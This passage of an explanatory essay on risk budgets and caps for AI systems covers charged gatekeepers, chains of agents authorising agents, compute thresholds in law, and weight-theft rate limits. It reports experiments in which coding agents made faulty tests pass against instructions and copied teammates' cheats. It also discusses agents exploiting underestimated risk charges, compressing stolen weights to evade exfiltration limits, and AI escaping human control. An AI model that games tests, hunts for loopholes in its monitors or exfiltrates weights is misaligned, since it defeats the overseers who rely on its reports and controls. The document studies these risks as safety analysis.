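2. Each P(Hᵢ) is the average of P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) over all possible histories. Since P(Hᵢ | Fᵢ₋₁) never exceeds aᵢ, P(Hᵢ) is at most the average of aᵢ.
3. The averages of the charges therefore add up to the average of their total. The total never exceeds δ, so its average doesn't either.

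This works for every n, so it also covers a sequence of actions with no fixed end.

The proof doesn't require the actions to be independent. Suppose two actions each carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If they can never both go wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1%. If they are independent, it is 0.9975%, and if they always fail together, it is 0.5%. The sum of the two risks is 1%, so it doesn't understate the chance of catastrophe in any of the three cases.

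When harm is measured as the probability of at least one catastrophe, the safety argument's bounding function is g(S) = S. The harms themselves don't have to be additive. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, describe a drone that flies through two rooms, with a different AI controller in each. The loss depends on the closest the drone comes to an obstacle, so the loss for the whole flight is the larger of the two rooms' losses, not their sum. The probabilities can still be budgeted by adding their limits. If one controller comes too close in at most 2% of flights and the other in at most 3%, the drone comes too close in at most 5% of flights. Shabadi and Alur use this rule to choose among combinations of agents. The rule holds whether or not the agents' losses are independent, but their proof that the choices are close to the best available requires independence.

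Agents can split a risk budget among their helpers as Agent Contracts splits tokens, but Wang charges for risky actions, not for creating helpers. In a simulation with invented quality scores, an agent had a 5% risk cap and each charge was 1%. If every draft used up a charge, the agent could compare only five drafts. When only the draft it acted on was charged, the best number to compare was 14, and the average result was 5.75% better after a deduction for the extra drafts.

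Each retry counts against the budget again, and a lasting permission must be counted at the risk of everything the agent may do with it. Renewing the cap also increases the total risk allowed. A new allowance of 0.01% every day adds up to 3.65% over a year.

### Choosing the dangerous half

The risk deducted from the budget for an action has to account for why an agent chose it. Suppose half of the possible actions carry no risk and half carry a risk of 2r. A monitor that reports r for every action is right on average. But if the parent agent can tell the two groups apart and requests only risky ones, each approved action has twice the risk the monitor reports.

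The parent needn't mean any harm. It might finish the easy cases in the sandbox and pass on only the difficult ones, which are also the risky ones. If r is 0.1%, a cap of 1% allows ten actions. The recorded total is then 1%, but the true total is 2%.

The error can be much larger when danger is rare. Suppose one action in a thousand carries all the risk, and the average risk per action is one in a million. If an agent picks out the dangerous actions, each one carries a risk of one in a thousand. If the agent's helpers also sort their own cases before passing them on, the filtering repeats at every level.

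The gatekeeper has to know how the parent chooses, but it doesn't have to see everything the parent saw. It could charge 2r if it knew that the parent passes on only the risky group. Testing the monitor on a random sample of actions doesn't reveal how the parent chooses. The right charge depends on what came before, as in the chain rule for information.

### When agents pass on the power to act

Wang also calculates what happens without a strict budget when agents can authorise other agents. Suppose each authorised agent independently causes a catastrophe with probability p and authorises R further agents on average. If an agent tries out three helpers and authorises each with probability 0.3, R is 0.9.

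Let h be the probability that neither an agent nor anyone downstream of it causes a catastrophe. The agent itself must cause none, which has probability 1 − p, and so must each of the groups descending from the agents it authorises. If the number of those agents follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, this gives

h = (1 − p) × e^(R(h − 1)).

Write x = 1 − h for the total risk. When x is small, the equation is approximately

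p = (1 − R)x + R²x²/2.

If R is below 1, the first term dominates and x is about p/(1 − R). This is the local risk times the average number of agents with authority, which is 2 for R = 0.5 and 10 for R = 0.9. At R = 1 the first term disappears and x is about √(2p). Above 1, the chain of authority may never die out. An endless chain of independent risks ends in catastrophe with certainty, so the total risk can't fall below the chance that the chain survives. Solving the equation for h gives these totals:

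| R | Total risk if p is 1 in 1,000 | Total risk if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20% | 0.0002% |
| 0.9 | 0.95% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.14% |
| 1.5 | 58.4% | 58.3% |

In the last row, making each agent a thousand times safer barely reduces the probability of catastrophe. Real chains are finite, which removes the floor on that probability, but a long chain can still be very dangerous.

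A strict budget holds in every row. With p at 1 in 1,000, a valid charge is 0.1%, so a cap of 1% allows ten agents to act. The gatekeeper refuses an eleventh, even if R is 1.5 and the chain would otherwise have grown forever. The total risk is therefore at most 1%. The drawback is that much of the work may never get done. Keeping R at 0.9 would also bring the average total charge to 1%, but some chains grow far beyond the average, and only the refusal stops those.

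The strict budget can also handle failures with a common cause, which the branching model leaves out. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all the agents share a defect that makes the first action catastrophic. An accurate charge for that action is then at least 2%, so a 1% cap forbids it. If the charge were based only on each agent's separate failures and came to 0.1%, the cap would allow the action.

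### Agents that copy one another

An experiment with AI agents shows how much a charge may have to change with the history. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. Vaid collected results from 20,111 agents across 17 experiments, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

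Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round, and no submission was marked as accepted. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents near a cheater might have differed from the others in some other way, but the same kind of effect appeared in the team experiments, which changed only what the record showed.

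Wang's bound limits the probability that any catastrophe happens, so copying a catastrophe can't break it. A minor violation can break it by coming first and making a catastrophe more likely. Suppose each cheat on a test has a 1% chance of letting a catastrophic bug through, so that an agent's action carries a 0.02% risk of catastrophe if its neighbours are honest and 0.44% if one of them cheats. A cap of 1% allows 50 actions if each is counted as 0.02%, but only two if each is counted as 0.44%. If agents with cheating neighbours take all 50 actions and the outcomes are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is about 20%.

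So a failure rate measured on agents working alone is not a valid conditional charge for agents that read one another's work. A gatekeeper that sees the shared record could raise the charge when a cheat appears, but it would need a separate estimate for each kind of history. Vaid's results give an idea of how many kinds there are:

- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it.
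- After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents copied an unmarked cheat, but 82% copied one that was marked as accepted.
- Of 68 single agents that read one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 team agents that had an empty record and didn't get that sentence, 4 did.
- Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% did. The rates without an earlier cheat were 32% in both cases.

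The model and the problem also matter. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the second problem Vaid gave the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. A charge of 44% would have been far too high there, which is safe but wastes the budget.

### Who could set the charges

Wang's theorem takes valid charges as given, and Wang acknowledges that it doesn't explain how to find them. One candidate comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), which considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true. Nobody knows which, so a cautious gatekeeper uses the theory that predicts the most harm. It ignores theories that the evidence has made very improbable, so that an absurd theory can't block an action.

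The gatekeeper starts with a probability for each theory and updates it as data come in. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every more probable theory. Let π be the starting probability of the true theory, and η the tolerated chance of failure. If α is less than η × π, then with probability at least 1 − η, the true risk of every action at every step is at most the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts.

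This fits Wang's condition well. The guarantee covers all possible actions at once, so an agent can't defeat it by choosing among them unless it knows something that isn't in the gatekeeper's data. If the gatekeeper charges the predicted maximum, the chance of any catastrophe is at most δ + η, where δ covers runs in which every charge is valid and η covers runs in which at least one is invalid.

The guarantee requires extreme caution. If the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and η is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100,000. Any theory that remains more probable than that and predicts certain disaster can block an action. The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list from the beginning, which nobody can check.

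Bengio and colleagues tried the method in a simple game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. Actions brought rewards, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the gatekeeper rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, explosions were common, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

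The gatekeeper in this game limits the risk of each action but not the total. According to the paper, 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion about 93% of the time. The charges for those actions add up to 250%, so a budget capped at 10% would have stopped the agent after the first one.

Later work keeps the limit for each step separate from the limit for the whole run. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI that only estimates probabilities and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by a set amount or more. If 1,000 answers in a row each raised the log-odds by just under 0.01, the odds would grow about 22,000-fold, from one in a billion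 to one in 45,000. The paper therefore sets a second limit for the whole run, but it assumes that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit.

Its main theorem bounds the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would exceed the limit for the whole run. The bound is R′ × C, where R′ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both factors keep the product small, but they don't measure either, so the theorem doesn't give a gatekeeper a number to count against the budget.

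The theorem also relies on estimates of harm from the available data, which may differ from the actual harm. It does not cover honest mistakes, misuse or interacting predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the work, presents the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems but calls the safety case "not an absolute guarantee".

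Another way to estimate how much of the risk budget an action uses is to measure how often models fail. With plain testing, a tester needs about three million runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a risk is below one in a million, and all the runs must be under the conditions in which the agent will act. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this number by testing a copy of the model whose internal activity they have altered so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then correct for how much more likely the alteration made each answer, which lets them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

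Their results also show that a single test can be misleading. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A charge measured on one wording may therefore be far too low for another.

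*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that estimates of how often models consume extreme amounts of resources vary substantially between models and between sets of prompts. An estimator can also return exactly zero for an event that does happen, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) accounts for this when scoring estimators. If a risk budget counted an action's probability of catastrophe as zero, an agent could repeat that action without limit.

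All of these methods become less reliable if an agent searches for actions whose risk the estimator underestimates. Suppose the estimator badly underestimates the risk of one action in 100. An agent that drafts 100 different actions at random has a 63% chance of including at least one of those, and if it then picks the action with the lowest charge, it may well pick one the estimator got wrong. Wang's scheme doesn't charge for drafts, which gives an agent more chances to find such errors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this among their open problems, asking how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

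Two charges need no estimate of this kind. A charge of 1 is valid for every action, but under any useful cap it rules the action out. A charge of 0 is valid for work in a sandbox that makes the catastrophe impossible. Someone has to justify any charge in between. With a cap of 1%, a charge of one in a million allows 10,000 actions and a charge of one in 10,000 allows 100. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there may be no evidence good enough to tell which of the two is right.

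## Ceilings on computation

Auditors can count computation, but they cannot directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. Training a language model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications on specialised chips. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations and would draw about seven megawatts throughout, so a project of that size is hard to hide.

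Computation is also hard to forge. A company can use an hour of chip time once or waste it, but can't copy it, so chip time behaves like an affine value even without a type checker. However, the same number of operations can take very different amounts of chip time, because chips work faster when they store numbers less precisely. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that halving the precision doubles the speed of older chips but makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips 4.4 times faster.

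*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that more dangerous plans need more computation, which is a reason to expect harm to increase with computation. An AI agent can escape human control only if it is good enough at skills such as hacking and deception, and more computing power makes it more likely to be good enough. More computing power also increases the damage an escaped agent could do, for example by designing biological weapons.

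If that is right, the bounding function for computation at least rises with the total, but setting a cap also requires knowing where the function becomes steep. The argument is also limited to agents. Bengio and colleagues expect an AI that only explains and predicts, like the predictor that LawZero presents as a guardrail, to become safer with more computing power. Its training has a single best solution, and they expect extra computation to bring the system closer to it. A cap on all computation would hold back that system as well.

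### Triggers and caps

Current laws use computation to determine which developers have extra duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing a systemic risk, unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

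California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the count. A developer that releases a model above this threshold must publish a report about it and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Neither law forbids crossing its threshold, so a company that meets its duties may go on to use 10²⁷ operations.

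In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to threaten human survival, published a draft treaty that would cap training computation. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret run that large on an unmonitored cluster would be very slow.

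MIRI's draft would also ban research on more efficient ways to train advanced models, ways to spread training across scattered machines, and better AI chips. It bans this research rather than budgeting it because nobody has a unit for counting ideas. Ideas are also not a linear resource, since one person can give an idea to a thousand others and still have it.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose capping the share of a company's computation used to improve AI capabilities. Companies would log all their chip use by purpose, and independent auditors would check the logs. In their example, 64% goes to capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They don't expect that to be enough, and want to use the year to put stricter rules in place.

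A cap set as a share of computing capacity is weak when that capacity is growing. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on computing rises about fourfold a year. If its computing capacity grows at the same pace, 15% of next year's capacity will equal 60% of this year's. A 15% cap would then allow almost as much capabilities research next year as the example company does today without a cap.

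Someone also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They treat activities that take little computation as negligible. That makes auditing manageable, but it overlooks small experiments that can reveal a better way to train every later model.

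### What a fixed cap is worth later

How capable a model becomes depends on how well its training uses each operation, as well as on how many operations there are. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes this as a product:

effective compute = efficiency × operations.

A cap on computation limits the number of operations but not how efficiently they are used. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured this efficiency for image recognition. They found that the number of operations needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a well-known system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

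Language models have improved much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It separates the gains due to more training computation from those due to better methods, and estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The table gives the value of a fixed cap of 10²⁶ operations, measured in operations at the efficiency of the year the cap begins.

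| Source of the estimate | Gain per year | Worth after one year | Worth after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. It would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. After about two years and seven months it would fall below MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, which explains why the draft treaty also restricts research. To keep its original effect without such restrictions, a cap would have to fall sixfold every year.

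The sixfold figure may be too high for a world with a cap. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured gain exists only because runs were growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 to train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with its 2025 methods, about a 3.3-fold gain. If it had tried the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that the correction is small for the way companies measure their progress.

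At Anthropic, the number of operations used in training is already an unreliable guide to a model's capability. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had usually been too high. backslashN adds that the figure includes training after the initial stage. There may be exceptions, and a reply in the same thread suggests that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, used more.

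SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a report for a new model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish considers 10²⁶ too high for this reason. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵, though McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. With progress at sixfold a year, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of it.

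Computation still matters, and according to IT之家, McCandlish still considers it an important foundation of AI research and development. A cap would slow progress even if efficiency kept rising. If training runs grew fourfold a year, in step with Anthropic's spending, and efficiency grew sixfold, effective compute would grow 4 × 6 = 24-fold a year. If the cap froze the number of operations, effective compute would grow sixfold, and a developer would need about 21 months to get as far as it would otherwise get in 12. The cap would therefore delay a harm but not bound it.

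Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has instead proposed limiting *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after its initial training. Better methods reduce the loss just as more operations do, so the limit wouldn't weaken as pretraining became more efficient. But the limit leaves out *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss. Largely because of reinforcement learning, o3 scored 149 on an index of capability, while GPT-4o scored 127.

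Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never uses the letter Z. Its measured loss would be infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. They still support limits on loss as one measure among several, but warn that every kind of limit lets companies build up something to use later: better methods under a limit on loss, or chips under a limit on operations. If a company's chips grew fourfold a year during a two-year cap on operations, it could make its training runs 16 times as large as soon as the cap ended.

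### Research effort as a substitute

Efficiency improves because people and AI systems look for better methods. Testing their ideas takes computation, so a cap on research computation might also make efficiency improve more slowly. The size of this effect would depend on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation, firms raise their ratio of computation to labour by σ%. Let K be research computation, L research labour and R the rate of progress. A standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight is

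R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(K × L), and as σ approaches 0, R approaches the smaller of K and L. Suppose a cap holds K at 1 while AI systems multiply the labour.

| σ | Progress with 10 times the labour | Progress with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Close to 0 | No change | No change |

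A cap on research computation therefore strongly limits progress if σ is well below 1. If σ is 0.5, progress can never exceed twice its original rate, however much labour is available. If σ is 2, adding labour can raise the rate without limit.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between computation and labour, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on the model. In the baseline model, computation and labour are strong substitutes. In a second model, σ is close to 0, so extra labour is almost useless without extra computation.

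The two models differ in what counts as an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, ten times as many chips let them run ten times as many. But if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the newest AI model, and AI models grow tenfold over the same period, the extra chips allow no more experiments than before. Records from four companies aren't enough to determine which model is right, and Whitfill and Wu had to construct their measures of research computation and wages from limited data.

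Later work hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour in research, but leaves out the computation that experiments need. Its results therefore don't apply if that computation is the bottleneck.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of Anthropic, where AI does much of the research. A small team spent 11 weeks at the company, studied internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speedup. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration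 to help from AI.

The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses these redactions, which Anthropic justified by saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

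The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), that large-scale reinforcement learning may have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced *reasoning models*, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. This explanation fits the public scores well, but METR's team also saw non-public data.

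Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. If better methods used to supply 60% of the growth in capability and larger training runs 40%, then doubling that growth without faster growth in training runs requires methods to go from supplying 60 points to 160, or 2.7 times as much. If σ = 1, with labour and experiments equally important and research computation unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra's estimate is roughly tenfold after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

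Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that research computation stayed the same. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress is proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. The argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on a record of its experiments. If the argument is correct, limiting research computation would work better than limiting the size of training runs.

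The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of Larsen and Dean's cap. Cutting capabilities research from 64% of computation to 15% leaves K at 0.23 of its former level, and progress at 0.52. A 3.3-fold increase in labour would cancel that out, which is far less than the help Anthropic's staff say they already get. However, AI systems that do research also need chips, so if the cap also covers the computation they use, the company can't increase their labour so easily and the slowdown would be greater.

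### Computation outside the ledger

A limit on training computation doesn't cover the computation used to run the model afterwards. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses for that token. If it uses 500 billion parameters, that is 10¹² operations per token, so another 10²⁶ operations would produce 100 trillion tokens. If an agent needed ten million tokens for a task that takes a person a day, this would cover ten million days of work, and none of it would count towards a training threshold. Yet running a model for longer, or running many agents at once, can achieve things that a single short answer can't.

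Different owners can also split the computation. If ten companies each train a specialised model with 10²⁵ operations and let the models work as a team, the total is 10²⁶, but no single run exceeds 10²⁵. This is another case of the pooling problem, although ten small models may well be less capable than one large one.

Pooling matters more for MIRI's draft treaty, because clusters of up to 16 H100s are not monitored. A thousand owners with 16 chips each could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than two days if their machines could train one model together without delays. Slow connections between sites currently make that difficult, and the draft restricts research into distributed training to keep it difficult.

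Other plans for slowing AI have a similar weakness. backslashN discusses Plan A, which would make new training methods public on the assumption that monitors could watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less than 10²⁶ operations to train, unmonitored clusters may be large enough soon or already. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, and that a pause couldn't last as long.

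A task that involves no training can be missing from the ledger entirely. To work out an RSA private key from the public one, an attacker has to *factor* a number in the public key, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. In 2020 Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues announced that they had factored an 829-bit RSA challenge number, using the open-source program CADO-NFS on ordinary processors. The work took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years.

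If somebody ran such a job on idle machines already bought for other work, a ledger of purchases would have no new entries. The standard method for numbers of this size is much better suited than training to spare time on scattered chips, because most of its work splits into independent pieces.

The usual formula for the method's running time implies that factoring a 1,024-bit number, once a common length for RSA keys, takes about 200 times as much work as factoring an 829-bit number. That is about 540,000 core-years, or a little over six months on a million cores if the work divides perfectly. A cap could protect such a key only if it counted every operation that large fleets of machines perform, including those that use otherwise idle capacity.

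## Which catastrophic risks a budget could bound

A budget can prevent a catastrophe without measuring harm if it keeps some necessary ingredient below the amount the catastrophe requires. To identify which catastrophes have such an ingredient, we first need to define catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than one million people or did more than $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took extra precautions.

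These figures are averages of opinions, not measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not represent equally bad outcomes. A million deaths are as bad as 100 billion dollars in losses only if one death counts as 100,000 dollars.

### Four tests

Budgets for booking requests, information, access rights and computation failed for different reasons, which suggest four tests for any proposed cap:

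- *Minimum*: the harm needs at least a certain amount of some input, as the booking site needed ten requests to crash.
- *Metering*: somebody counts that input everywhere people can obtain it. Idle computers that a company already owns fail this test.
- *Know-how*: better methods can't push the minimum below the cap, as better training methods do with a cap on computation.
- *Pooling*: people or agents can't combine separate allowances to reach the minimum.

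A single inequality covers all four. Let m be the smallest amount of the input with which anybody could do the harm, using the best methods available. Let B₁, …, Bₙ be the caps on everybody who has an allowance, and U the amount that people can obtain without any meter recording it. The caps prevent the harm if

U + B₁ + … + Bₙ < m.

A type checker can enforce each B, but U, n and m are facts about the world. When the inequality fails, a cap on a rate, such as bytes per day, can still delay the harm until somebody has gathered m. If the harm keeps growing beyond m, a cap can also reduce it.

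### Stealing a model's weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights of a large model fill a terabyte (10¹² bytes) or more, and a thief who copies them over a network has to send all those bytes through the developer's equipment.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are large, transferring them under these limits creates unusual traffic that security systems can detect and block. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary and experimental in its full report on these protections. It expected them to become strict enough over time that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very hard to steal the weights before being caught.

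Brown, Rivera and colleagues model such a theft in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They assume the thief has already broken into the server and has a fixed chance p of being caught each day. If the transfer takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. The table applies this to a one-terabyte model with p = 2%, and assumes the worst case, in which the thief can use the entire daily limit.

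| What the thief moves | Time at 10 GB a day | Chance of success | Time at 1 GB a day | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights (1,000 GB) | 100 days | 13% | 1,000 days | Almost zero |
| Compressed 16-fold (62.5 GB) | 6 days | 88% | 63 days | 28% |
| Compressed 100-fold (10 GB) | 1 day | 98% | 10 days | 82% |

The lower rows matter because a thief can accept compression that a business can't. A business needs compressed weights that run quickly, whereas a thief can spend time repairing them afterwards. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model about 16-fold, then retrained it briefly on roughly 0.01% as much text as its original training used. It lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker, since it relies largely on how closely a bigger model's compressed weights matched the originals. Even so, know-how has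 greatly lowered the minimum, and a limit that seemed to prevent theft may only delay it by a few days.

The company can also lower its limit by compressing the answers it sends to customers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), reduced chatbot answers to about a tenth of their size without losing anything. A company that needs 10 GB a day for its customers could then manage with 1 GB, which moves it to the right-hand columns of the table.

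Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a much stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers yes or no to questions from a weaker model, and the weaker model writes the reply. With ten such answers per request, the stronger model would send out 1.25 megabytes a day to serve a million daily requests. At that rate, sending out even weights compressed to 10 GB would take 22 years. But customers would get worse replies. On easier tests, ten answers from Anthropic's large model Opus let its small model Haiku solve 23% to 72% of the problems that only the larger models had solved at first. Haiku solved 19% to 67% when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from the questioning itself.

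Limits on outgoing data work only on the routes they cover. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a copy on a drive. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers that use new techniques. An *air-gapped* network, which has no connection to the outside, would give stronger protection. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, although it had mostly tested how much isolation reduced productivity and had put less work into physical security.

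### Copying a model by imitation

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called *distillation*, and companies routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged over 16 million messages with it.

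That is about 670 exchanges per account, so a cap of 1,000 per account would have let all of them through if the traffic was evenly spread. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens of four bytes each, they came to only 64 GB. A limit on outgoing data can't block these answers without also blocking customers, because answers are what the company sells.

The main weakness of a cap here is that one buyer can pool the allowances of many accounts. Anthropic looks for coordinated activity across accounts to find out which allowances belong to the same buyer, but when it bans an account, the services that resell access replace it with a new one. There is also no known minimum number of answers needed to copy a model, since more answers make a better copy. A cap can make imitation slower and less complete, and Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way usually perform much worse than the original.

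### Counting fissile material

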